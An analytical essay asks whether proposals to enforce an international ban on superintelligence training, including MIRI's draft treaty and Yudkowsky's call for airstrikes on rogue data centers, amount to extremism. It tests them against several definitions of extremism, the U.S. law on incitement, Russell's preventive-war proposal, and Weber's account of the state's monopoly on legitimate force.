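# Is it extremism to propose enforcing an international AI treaty by military force?

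## The proposal to enforce an AI treaty by force

Some researchers believe that AI may soon become powerful enough to kill everyone. They want governments to stop its development by international agreement, with military force as a last resort. In the best-known version of this proposal, published in TIME on March 29, 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argued that states should halt large AI training runs worldwide and be ready to bomb a data center that defied the halt. Critics described this as a call for violence, while defenders said it was how enforced treaties ordinarily work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea into a full draft treaty, with a clause on when a state may attack.

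These writers are worried about superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would not do what its makers wanted and would not care about human life. He thinks the most likely result is that everyone on Earth would die. Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, argue from a weaker premise. They concede that experts disagree about the danger, but many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and the four authors consider even that far too high to accept.

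### Training runs, chips and a worldwide limit

Developers train a modern AI system with software that feeds it huge amounts of data and keeps adjusting its parameters, the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP), and they call the computing power it uses "compute". Scher and colleagues attribute recent advances primarily to more compute and secondarily to better algorithms.

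Compute on this scale comes from AI chips, which are processors designed for AI arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 is a common yardstick, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would take about a week to complete a training run of 10^22 operations and two years to complete one of 10^24. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^25 operations, a size that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed, would take nearly 1,200 H100s a hundred days. The chips have to exchange results continually over very fast connections, so developers normally put them close together.

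A frontier training run therefore needs a building full of expensive hardware and a lot of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and below 100 they expect the search to be quite difficult. The chip supply also depends on a few companies. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty, from May 2026, Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only ASML makes.

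These facts make a compute moratorium conceivable. Such a moratorium would ban training AI systems with more than a set amount of computing power. Governments can count chips much more easily than they can track software. They can also reach a violator's chips, because they are in a building that inspectors can visit and aircraft can strike. In this debate, a "rogue data center" is a large cluster of AI chips, in any country, that someone runs in defiance of the moratorium.

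The limit has to be worldwide because a superintelligence would endanger people everywhere, whoever built it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Any fixed limit would also become less effective as algorithms improved. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. A system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years, which a few dozen chips could manage in days. The draft treaty therefore restricts research into better algorithms and chips as well as training.

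### The 2023 passage

Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. He declined to sign it because he thought it asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs, the usual type of AI chip), cap the compute anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. They would immediately make multinational agreements to keep the banned training from moving abroad, and they would track every GPU sold.

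Yudkowsky turns to force directly after these measures. If intelligence reports that "a country outside the agreement is building a GPU cluster," he proposed being "less scared of a shooting conflict between nations" than of a breach of the moratorium, and being willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike."

Yudkowsky wrote this in the imperative, without naming who should act, but he almost certainly meant governments. The essay is about what policymakers should do, the next paragraph refers to "allied nuclear countries," and states have the intelligence services and air forces that the proposal requires. He did not ask any private person to attack anything. The proposal is also conditional on an agreed compute moratorium. None is in force, so no existing data center is rogue in his sense.

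The target is more surprising, because Yudkowsky's sentence concerns a country that never signed the treaty rather than one that signed it and cheated. Such a country has broken no promise, though it has ignored a rule that other countries made.

The passage also says little about what should happen before an airstrike. In its scenario, an agreement is in place, the signatories are tracking chips, and an intelligence service has found the cluster. Yudkowsky did not mention a warning, an inspection, sanctions or an appeal to the United Nations. "Be willing to" describes readiness, so a charitable reader can assume that diplomacy comes first, but the passage does not say so. The trigger is the construction of a cluster, before anyone has trained anything on it.

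Much of the first coverage focused on the bombing. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, led its headline with the airstrike. Mike Solana, in *Bomb the Data Centers (Smart People Agree)*, wrote of a suggestion that "we start bombing data centers," which leaves out both the agreement and the condition. Futurism reported that Yudkowsky wanted to end AI "militantly" and "by any means necessary," words he had not used. The harshest headline was VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, which drew on his remark about accepting some risk of a nuclear exchange. That remark became a separate controversy. Yudkowsky replied in notes of March 30 and 31 that he had called for law and treaty and had openly said that both ultimately rest on force. He defended lawful force again in 2026. He conceded to critics that most international agreements bind only those who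 sign them, and that it is "extraordinary" for an alliance to announce that it intends to strike a non-signatory, although he saw a precedent in Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor. He kept the idea because he thought a plan that needed every country's voluntary signature could never work, but he did not expect any government to adopt the idea.

### The draft agreement

MIRI's treaty text exists in two versions. The September 2025 draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Scher and three colleagues, not including Yudkowsky, published the revised text that November, with commentary on each article. They offer it as an illustration of what governments could adopt if they came to share the authors' view of the danger. They describe its numbers as best guesses and acknowledge that the political will for it does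 not yet exist.

The core of the draft is a set of limits on compute. A state that joins (a party) may not conduct or permit a training run of more than 10^24 operations, or more than 10^23 for further training of an existing model. Runs between 10^22 and the ceiling need prior approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs need no approval. Parties must also move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities and allow monitoring. People could keep using existing AI systems, and a technical body could grant exemptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

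These limits are below what was normal in the industry when the proposal was written. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and according to the proposal, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. None of those models was a superintelligence. The limits are deliberately low because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, and because better algorithms will allow a training run of any given size to produce a more capable model.

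The low training limit matters for the use of force because the draft treaty treats exceeding it as evidence of intent. Article II describes superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A provision among the definitions says that AI development that breaks the training limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence." An accuser therefore has to show only an unauthorized run above the limit, and the accused state cannot defend itself by denying that aim. The presumption makes the rule enforceable, since no inspector can see a developer's intentions. It also means that a government could come under suspicion of endangering humanity for a training run of a size that several companies had already completed by 2025.

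An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, and others may join later. The Council acts by consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the technical body that administers the limits. The Council also approves challenge inspections, in which the host country must give access to a suspected site within 24 hours.

Article XI sets out what happens when one party suspects another of a violation. The suspected party has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining party can take it to the Council. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, require the party to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues kept the deadlines short because they hoped parties would wait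 for a ruling before using force. This procedure does not cover countries outside the agreement. The Council may ask them for information, but the draft gives them no right to a hearing.

### Article XII

Article XII of the draft contains the rules for Protective Action, its term for sabotage, seizure or military action against a project to build superintelligence. The article begins by justifying such action on the grounds that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party, that states have a right of self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and that the speed of the threat may require them to act before it materializes. The draft's assertion does not settle whether international law allows this.

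A party may act when there is "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is carrying out, or imminently intends to carry out, activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the agreement's limits. The draft does not define credible evidence or name anyone who must examine it beforehand. The action has to be "necessary and proportionate," and it should be a last resort. Measures such as trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans, or an appeal to the UN Security Council come first, but a party need not try all of them or wait a set period to see whether they work.

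The duty to try other measures first applies only "outside of emergencies and time-sensitive situations," and the acting state judges for itself whether it faces one. Such situations could be the usual case. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use for sixteen chips, a cluster of 5,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 limit in less than two and a half days. Sanctions take months or years to have an effect, and even the five days that Article XI allows for an explanation would be too long. Scher and colleagues note that a country which already has chips might build a superintelligence quickly once it decided to defy the agreement, leaving others little time to stop it. But a run just above the limit would be no larger than runs that developers completed in 2025 without disaster, so a state could face an emergency under the rule when there was no actual emergency. The text includes no guidance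 on telling the two apart.

The permitted actions include sabotaging AI development through cyber operations, seizing chip clusters, using military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and physically disabling facilities that directly enable the work. The listed targets are all things or places, and the draft does not propose attacks on researchers. However, the list is open-ended, and the article has no rule about which weapons a state may use.

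Parties carrying out a Protective Action must minimize harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements," which leaves the attacker considerable discretion. They may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory, changing a regime, extracting resources or pursuing wider military aims. The acting state must also publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security permits, that gives its purpose, identifies the activities and assets it is attacking, and commits it to stopping under stated conditions. It must end the operation once the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased, once the other side has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the hardware, or once the acting state itself concludes that the threat has passed.

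No one reviews a Protective Action until after it is taken, when the Executive Council examines it. If the Council finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can respond with the measures available under Article XI. The September version, *Article XII* on the If Anyone Builds It website, also required the Council to report to a conference of all the parties. The November text does not, so the review stays within the Council. Its two members, the United States and China, decide by consensus, so either could apparently block a finding against itself if it carried out a strike.

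### A single state's decision

Much of the dispute over the proposal concerns the words "a State Party may undertake," which let one government decide alone that the evidence is credible, that the situation is too urgent for sanctions, and that a strike is proportionate. The Council can recommend a strike, but no state needs its permission. Any state that joined would have this power, not just the two leading countries, and that could include a neighbor with an old quarrel with the target. The ban on pretexts and the later review are meant to discourage abuse, and both depend on the judgment of other states after the facility has been destroyed.

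The other parties promise not to regard a measured Protective Action as a provocation, answer it with reprisals or sanctions, or treat it as an act of aggression. The promise covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, and the Council may need time to decide whether an action did. Until then, a party whose data center had been bombed would have to judge for itself whether the bombing was lawful.

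The draft treaty also covers countries that have not joined it. Article XII applies to "a Party or a non-Party," and Article I bars non-parties from having unsupervised AI chips that could lead to superintelligence, "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth." The other parties would have to accept an attack on a non-party, but the country attacked has made no such promise and could treat the attack as an act of war. This is the case Yudkowsky had in mind in 2023, and the one in which the draft's safeguards against escalation are weakest.

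A state could not end the risk of attack by withdrawing either, so a government that signed would be accepting that risk for its successors too. Under Article XV, a party may withdraw with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to the Council's control or make them permanently unusable. Afterwards it is treated as a non-party and "remains subject to Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is working on superintelligence.

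MIRI's own summary is milder than the treaty text on both points, so the text is a better basis for judging the proposal. The summary says Article XII obliges parties to refrain from force except in emergencies or after exhausting the alternatives, but the text requires only that they try some other approach first. The summary of Article XV covers the notice period and the duty to cooperate but omits the continuing exposure to attack.

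Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements often leave the use of force implicit, but they give two reasons for stating it. First, they write that "this deterrence regime is core to the effectiveness of the agreement," and deterrence works better when every government knows in advance what would bring an attack. It has to work even on leaders who think that a superintelligence would be good for them. Second, a written clause can contain restrictions, such as the public statement and the ban on regime change, that an unspoken understanding could not. Yudkowsky had made the first argument in his notes of March 2023. He reasoned that if several countries believed a large GPU cluster could kill their populations, they would destroy it whatever the owner threatened, and that the worst outcome would be for the owner to have expected them to back down.

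## What makes a proposal extremist

People who call the proposal extremist may mean that hardly anyone agrees with it, that it endorses violence, that it is hostile to some group or to democratic rights, or that its supporters refuse to compromise. Evidence for one of these charges often doesn't support the others. The philosopher Quassim Cassam writes in *Replies to Elizabeth Frazer and Daniel Gordon* that calling someone an extremist is "a political act with political consequences." British government departments, for example, use an official definition of extremism to avoid funding people who meet it or giving them a platform.

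### Distance from mainstream opinion

Political scientists often place voters and parties on a line, from left to right or from liberal to authoritarian, and call those near the ends extreme. In this sense extremism is only distance from the norm, as the political theorist Elizabeth Frazer observes in a review of Cassam's book *Extremism*.

The proposal meets this test, at least in its use of force, and neither Yudkowsky nor Scher and colleagues think governments are ready for it. Its goal is less unusual than its means. In late 2025 tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public supported it. The statement did not mention airstrikes, but other writers have also proposed strikes on data centers.

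Calling a view rare or radical is a weak objection, because a view that few people hold or that would change a great deal can still be right. According to Frazer, Cassam counts nineteenth-century campaigners against slavery as radicals, not extremists, because their cause was just and their methods were restrained. Martin Luther King Jr. was willing to accept the label "extremist" and thought the real question was "what kind of extremists we will be," a line that the publisher of Cassam's *Extremism* quotes. Yudkowsky's plan is radical, since it would put an entire industry's hardware under international supervision.

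### Violence as a method

Researchers who study extremism often have private violence in mind. In *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), written for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, Jordyn Abrams traces modern anti-technology extremism to Theodore Kaczynski, the American mail bomber known as the Unabomber. Abrams also applies the term to people who use their concerns about AI to justify violence.

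In this usage, an extremist uses or endorses violence outside lawful channels. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky rejects private attacks and wants only governments to use force, under rules that everyone can learn and obey. If an airstrike under the treaty would be lawful, his proposal is not extremist by this definition. If it would be unlawful, he is asking governments to break the law, and whether his proposal is extremist depends on whether a government's order counts as a lawful channel.

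Cassam calls people "methods extremists" if they pursue political goals by extreme methods, and he does not think that official orders settle whether the label applies. In *Extremism is a state of mind* (2021), he notes that the soldiers who invaded Iraq wore uniforms and followed the orders of an elected government, but he considers this a poor reason to deny that the war's supporters were methods extremists. He also clears some people who broke the law of the charge, including the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in 1944 and Nelson Mandela, whose movement took up arms against apartheid.

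It is harder to explain what makes a method extreme. Cassam first considers judging the act by itself. Cruelty alone seems enough to make some acts extreme, such as the Islamic State's burning of a captured Jordanian pilot alive in a cage. But standards of cruelty vary, and in Tudor England beheading was considered humane compared with other punishments. Some extreme methods are also not cruel to anyone else. Bobby Sands, an IRA prisoner, starved himself to death over 66 days to win political status for IRA inmates. Cassam concludes that context matters, including whether the cause is just. In his view, someone who fights for a just cause need not be a methods extremist if the violence is necessary, proportionate and discriminating, meaning that it spares people who are not legitimate targets.

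The airstrike proposal does fairly well on discrimination, because its targets are buildings and hardware, although the draft treaty gives civilians only qualified protection. The cause is just if the danger is real. It is much less clear whether a strike would be necessary, since sanctions or negotiation might work, or proportionate, since it might start a war. Cassam's test gives no result until someone answers these questions.

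Rik Peels, another scholar of extremism, has complained that under this definition a social scientist must decide whether a group's cause is just before classifying the group. Cassam accepts that the concept is irreducibly normative. A critic of the AI proposal therefore cannot use the word "extremist" as a reason to reject it, because the critic must first show that the force is unjustified, which would already settle the argument.

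### Hostility to a group or to democratic rights

In *Extremism* (2018), J. M. Berger defines extremism in terms of group identity. Extremists believe that their own group's success or survival "can never be separated from the need for hostile action" toward another group. The hostility must be unconditional. A political party is not extremist merely for wanting to beat its rivals, because it can win within the rules and without harming them. Berger writes that "war is not automatically extremist, but a genocidal war is." The definition covers governments as well as private groups.

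The proposal does not meet the definition of extremism. A country can avoid attack by not building a large cluster, or by shutting down one it has built. The possible targets share no race, religion or nationality, and Yudkowsky urged governments to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests" in his 2023 TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. A violation also would not oblige anyone to attack. MIRI notes that Article I of the draft treaty does not require parties to enforce the ban on non-parties, only to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to do so.

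Yudkowsky does think survival requires a threat of force, and the threat would last as long as the treaty. A critic could call that extremist, but every criminal law also contains a lasting threat against those who break it. Berger counts a law as extremist when legislators craft it to target an identity, as with the Jim Crow segregation laws. The proposal is not extremist by this standard because it sets conditions on the use of force. Its appeal to self-defense does not settle the matter, since, as Berger points out, violent extremists may also present their violence as defensive or preemptive. If the treaty's members decided that one particular nation was bound to cheat and had to be attacked whatever it did, their policy would come much closer to extremism in Berger's sense.

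The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* (2024) also covers threats to democracy. It defines extremism as the "promotion or advancement of an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance" with one of three aims: destroying other people's fundamental rights, undermining or replacing British parliamentary democracy, or deliberately making it easier for others to do either. The definition applies to England and is not law. Lord Hanson, a minister, apologized for calling it "statutory" in a debate in Parallel Parliament's *Counter-Extremism Strategy Debate* (2026). It still has influence. A month later, the government's plans included embedding it across departments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 9th March 2026* (2026).

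The proposal resembles one of the official examples, justifying violence towards a group to discourage its members from using their legal rights, but it differs in two ways. Companies may legally build large data centers today, and the threat of bombing is meant to deter them. But Yudkowsky wants governments to change the law first, and the guidance expressly protects campaigning for a change in the law. A strike would also be meant to stop a danger, not to deprive anyone of rights, although it could kill people in the building.

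The proposal therefore probably falls outside the UK definition. This conclusion is weakest for countries that stay out of the treaty, because a large data center would still be legal there. Lowe objects in *New UK Definition of Extremism* that the wording covers groups that people would not normally associate with extremism. The wording is broad enough that an unsympathetic official might apply it to the proposal too.

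### Refusal to compromise

Cassam also describes an extremist mindset, which according to Frazer includes a preoccupation with purity and humiliation, anger and self-pity, a readiness to celebrate violence, and the belief that compromise is rotten. These are traits of people, so they cannot show that a proposal is extremist, since a fanatic and a cautious diplomat could support the same treaty.

The evidence on whether Yudkowsky himself rejects compromise is mixed. He told the New York Times that anything short of a ban was a "sad little consolation prize on the way to death." The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* takes this as proof that he leaves no middle ground. But Yudkowsky (2023) began the TIME essay by granting that a six-month pause "would be better than no moratorium" and that he respected the people who had signed the letter. He has also been willing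 to help improve a weaker measure. When supporters of a proposed national ban on new data centers asked for his opinion, he objected that a superintelligence built abroad would be just as deadly. They later added limits on chip exports, which pleased him.

Yudkowsky's firmness about the ban may come from what he believes about the danger, just as an engineer who expects a bridge to collapse would close it to all traffic. He may be badly wrong about AI, but a mistaken forecast is different from contempt for politics. He also doesn't celebrate violence, and writes that he hopes the law will need little force. He shows some of the inflexibility that Cassam describes, but few of the other traits.

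### The legal test for incitement

American law on incitement is much narrower than any of these definitions. The leading case began when a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio invited a television crew to film a rally. He said there might have to be "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people. An Ohio court convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

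In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a Klan leader's conviction and held that a state may punish advocacy of force only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to have that effect. Teaching that violence is morally necessary is not enough. Quoting an earlier case, the Court distinguished such teaching from "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it to such action." According to a commentary on the case, the Klan leader's conditional wording helped him because "might have to be taken" was not an immediate call for violence.

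The TIME essay is not incitement under this test. Yudkowsky was trying to persuade policymakers, and the strike he described depended on a treaty that no government had begun to negotiate, so no reader could have carried it out the next day. The essay would not be incitement even if the strike would violate international law, since Americans may lawfully argue for an unlawful war.

Whether someone is an extremist is therefore a separate question from whether the law forbids what they say. The Klan leader also wanted Black people sent to Africa and Jews to Israel, which was legal to say but extremist by Berger's definition. The British guidance acknowledges that most extremist material is legal. Conversely, a man who urges an angry crowd to smash the windows of a shop that cheated him may be guilty of incitement, but nobody would call him an extremist.

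### Russell's threat to the Soviet Union

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known opponent of war, made a proposal much like Yudkowsky's. After 1945, while only the United States had atomic bombs, he wanted a Western alliance to demand international control of atomic energy and tell the Soviet Union, "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you." In 1947 he thought it "highly probable" that the Soviets would give way. If they did not, he reasoned, only one side would have atomic bombs for the next year or two, and "the war might be so short as not to involve utter ruin." He feared that the alternative was an arms race followed by a far worse war.

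Scholars disagree about what to call this. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, considers it a conditional and relatively mild form of preventive war, because in public Russell mostly expected the threat to work. But in a private letter of May 1948, Russell wrote that communism "must be wiped out" and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, denies that he publicly advocated preventive war at all. Blitz compares him to a police officer who mentions the death penalty to get a confession, rather than a prosecutor who demands it after the verdict and actually wants it. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell did call for preventive war, and that the condition meant little because the ultimatum required the Soviet Union to give up its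 sovereignty. Perkins answers that the country would have lost only the right to arm itself and make war, and could have remained socialist.

Some of Russell's listeners forgot the condition. He spoke at Westminster School in London in November 1948, and Nigel Lawson, then a pupil there and later Britain's finance minister, remembered him calling for a nuclear attack on Russia before it got the bomb. Sibthorp, who had organized the meeting, agreed in *Philosophic doubt* (1970). In the published account, however, Russell compared war with the alternatives only "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in." Early coverage of the TIME essay also left out its condition. Russell's later statements did not help his defenders. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war against Russia, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (The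 Spectator, 1996).

Distance from the mainstream is a useless test here, because the answer depends on whose opinion counts as normal. Russell would have been a moderate among Pentagon planners but an extremist among Cambridge students. Perkins notes that the planners were secretly preparing surprise nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union at the time. A major American policy paper of 1950 described preventive war as generally unacceptable to Americans, and that November the Cambridge University Labour Club condemned Russell's statements by 28 votes to 8, according to Bone's *Two Letters on Preventive War*.

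Russell's public position was not extremist under Berger's definition, since the Soviets could have avoided war by accepting the terms. This seems too lenient. Anyone could escape the label by attaching a condition to a threat of mass killing, even one the other side was very unlikely to accept. Lackey's objection is strong on this point, and the private letter is harder to defend against the charge of extremism than the speeches.

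Cassam's test works better because it depends on whether the violence was necessary. Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but proposed inviting the Soviets to join and going ahead without them if they refused. The American diplomat George Kennan recommended patient containment and warned that threats could leave Soviet leaders unable to back down without losing prestige. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the war that Russell feared did not follow. The world may have been lucky, but the outcome is still evidence that Russell was too quick to think war necessary.

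Yudkowsky's proposal is milder than Russell's. Russell would have gone to war over a refusal to join, while the draft AI treaty leaves a country alone if it stays out and keeps no unsupervised chips that could lead to superintelligence. Russell was also prepared for an atomic war, while Yudkowsky proposes a conventional strike on one facility. But both proposals rely on a guess about how a hostile government would respond. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky imagines North Korea, which he credits with about 50 nuclear bombs, building a secret data center with stolen chips. He would warn its leaders and then destroy the site if they refused to shut it down. He doubts they would retaliate with nuclear weapons, and he would go ahead despite the risk.

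### Deterrence, elections and pacifism

A government that practices nuclear deterrence threatens to kill millions of people if another country attacks. Hardly any method is more extreme in itself, so a definition based only on the act would classify the British, French and American governments as extremist. Few people use the word that way. Defining extremism as distance from the mainstream avoids this result, but only because voters are used to the policy, which is a bad reason. Berger's definition excludes these governments for a better reason, which is that the other side can avoid retaliation by not attacking. Cassam's test does not settle the question, because a threat to destroy whole cities is defensive but not discriminating.

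The comparison with nuclear deterrence only partly supports the AI proposal. If a conditional threat to destroy cities is not extremist, then a conditional threat to destroy a data center is not extremist merely because it involves bombs. But nuclear retaliation would follow an attack, whereas the strike on a data center would come before anyone had been harmed.

Suppose a citizen campaigns for a candidate who promises to invade a neighboring country in breach of international law. A definition based on lawful channels is ambiguous here, because the campaign is legal but the war is not. The British guidance protects lawful campaigning, so the citizen would probably escape the label even if the aim was conquest, which is the guidance's least plausible result. Cassam's remarks on Iraq suggest that the citizen could well be a methods extremist. Under Berger's definition, the answer depends on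 motive. A voter who thinks the nation can never be safe while the neighboring people exist is an extremist, while one who only wants their oil field is greedy and aggressive but not extremist. If strikes on data centers turn out to be illegal, Yudkowsky's position will resemble this citizen's, though his motive is much better.

A pacifist who would not fight even an invading army counts as an extremist if the word means someone far from the norm, since such people are rare, or if it means someone unwilling to compromise. Both conclusions are implausible, because the pacifist threatens nobody. Frazer asks whether harm is what should bother people about extremists, and this example suggests that it is.

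### The objection that states get a free pass

Definitions of extremism that focus on private groups seem to exempt governments without giving a reason. Under such a definition, a militia that bombs a power station is extremist, but a government that orders its air force to bomb the same station is carrying out policy. A movement could also stop counting as extremist by seizing power, even if its beliefs stayed the same. This is a good objection to any definition that treats a government's orders as a lawful channel. It has some force against the British definition, which is mainly about threats to people and institutions in the UK. It does not apply to Berger's or Cassam's definition, since both allow that governments can be extremist.

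Defenders of the narrower usage can answer that there are better charges against states. Starting a war in manifest violation of the UN Charter is aggression, and deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime. Both have legal definitions, and a prosecutor can prove either without showing that the accused held an extremist ideology. If a government bombed a foreign data center without legal justification, "aggression" would be a more exact term for the wrong than "extremism".

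This answer is convincing for governments, even though powerful ones rarely face trial, but it does not cover people who only make proposals. Aggression is a crime of leaders who can direct a state's armed forces, which a magazine essayist cannot do. The fair accusation against Yudkowsky would be that he recommends an unlawful or unjustified attack. To prove it, a critic would have to show that the strike could not be legitimate self-defense or that it would do more harm than it prevented.

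## State force and private violence

Most critics of the proposal have said that Yudkowsky called for violence, and few have argued about self-defense. His defenders, relying on an old idea of what a state is, answer that people don't usually call it violence when governments enforce a law.

### The monopoly on legitimate force

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the standard account in a 1919 lecture, *Politics as a Vocation*. States have pursued almost every imaginable goal, so he defined them by their means. For Weber, a state is a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory." Other people may use force there only if the state allows it, as when a shop owner holds a thief until the police arrive.

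Weber used "legitimate" to mean that people accept the state's right to use force, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader, or belief in the legal rules that officials follow. A brutal government can be legitimate in this sense, so his definition does not show that a state's violence is right. It does help explain why people judge the same act differently depending on who does it. They would call a man a kidnapper if he locked his neighbor in a basement for stealing, but they accept a prison guard locking up a thief.

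A state's monopoly on legitimate force also ends at its border. American police could raid an illegal data center in Texas, but they have no such right in Kazakhstan, where another government claims the monopoly. No world government claims it everywhere. Besides citing Weber, defenders of an enforced AI treaty therefore have to show that governments acting together abroad are enough like police at home.

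### Yudkowsky's argument from predictability

Yudkowsky makes this case in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he published in April 2026 after someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both campaign groups condemned the attack.

Yudkowsky concedes that lawful force hurts as much as any other force, but he argues that people can predict it and avoid it. Someone who pays their taxes, for example, knows that nobody will shoot them over taxes. He thinks that even under an unjust law, a peasant who has to hand over two-thirds of the harvest for little in return gains something from knowing how to avoid violence. He is describing a well-run state, and he admits that not all countries are like that.

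His next premise is that lawful force comes from only a few sources. Almost any American can learn the rules that their country, state, county and city enforce, but nobody could learn all the rules if any stranger with a grievance might attack. Friedrich Hayek, an economist whom many libertarians admire, made a similar point in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944). He defined the rule of law as government under rules announced in advance, so that people can foresee how officials will use their power and plan around it.

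Yudkowsky adds that a good law works mainly as a warning. He wants the force behind an AI treaty to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided," so a strike would mean the policy had partly failed. He therefore prefers blunt threats to diplomatic ones. He suggests that Germany invaded Poland in 1939 partly because Hitler read Britain's courteous warnings as conciliatory. A reader objected that Hitler had consulted his foreign minister, Ribbentrop, who was convinced the British were bluffing. If the reader is right, a blunter warning might not have helped, because threats deter only people who believe them.

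Yudkowsky argues that a treaty against superintelligence would be a law of this kind. Almost nobody could break it, since a violator would need billions of dollars and a large supply of smuggled chips. Altman would have to fear only the authorities he already fears, who would forbid him, like everyone else, to build a superintelligence. Yudkowsky says that in ordinary language "violence" means force that people can't predict or avoid and that might come from anywhere. He concludes that calling for a treaty is not calling for violence.

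The argument is persuasive about laws within a well-run country but weaker when extended to the treaty. The draft treaty's limits on computing are clear enough, but each party may decide for itself when to strike, so each new member is another possible attacker. If 100 countries joined, a country outside the treaty would have to guess how 100 governments might interpret its plans. Leaving the decision to strike to the Executive Council would fix much of this problem.

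Yudkowsky has also changed how much he emphasizes the importance of the force staying unused. In his notes of March 2023, he wrote that threatening sanctions or war without ever having to carry out the threat is not very different morally from carrying it out. He thought George Orwell would have cared more about how many people actually died, and he granted that Orwell had a point. The view he attributes to Orwell is better, because a law that everyone obeys and that kills nobody is much better than one that kills people every year. Still, whoever makes the threat has to accept some chance of carrying it out.

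### Whether all law is violence

Some libertarians reject the distinction between law and violence. They argue that a driver who refuses to pay a parking fine, ignores the court and resists arrest will eventually face someone with a gun. They conclude that every law rests on violence, and that anyone who asks for a law is asking for violence. Yudkowsky learned this from something he read as a child, and he still accepts that law rests on force. But he replies that most people see a moral difference between a tax collector and a bandit.

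Popular opinion doesn't settle the matter, but a bigger problem with the objection is that if a call for speed limits is also a call for violence, using that label doesn't identify anything wrong with the AI treaty in particular. A libertarian can answer that the amount of violence matters and that a bomb needs a much stronger justification than a parking fine. That is true, but the argument is then about whether the treaty justifies the force needed to enforce it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that he had been frank about that force partly to help honest critics make that argument.

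A few days after the attack on Altman's home, the podcast host Liron Shapira debated the question with John Alioto, an AI engineer, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* Alioto doesn't think parking tickets are violence, but he counts any appeal for an airstrike as a call for violence, even if the strike would be lawful and morally right. When Shapira asked about a policy of shooting intruders who come close to blowing up infrastructure, Alioto considered it violent but justified. This is a sensible use of the word, because it leaves open whether the violence is wrong.

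Alioto then weakened his own position by saying he would have had no complaint if Yudkowsky had asked for "sufficient enforcement," which he would have taken to include possible military action. The same people might die under either wording. In 2023 Yudkowsky had defended his bluntness by citing Orwell's warning that euphemisms help governments win support for brutal policies, and "sufficient enforcement" is a good example. Shapira also had a practical objection to the phrase. Lawmakers might settle for a penalty of a billion dollars a year, which a country that hoped to get rich from superintelligence would happily pay.

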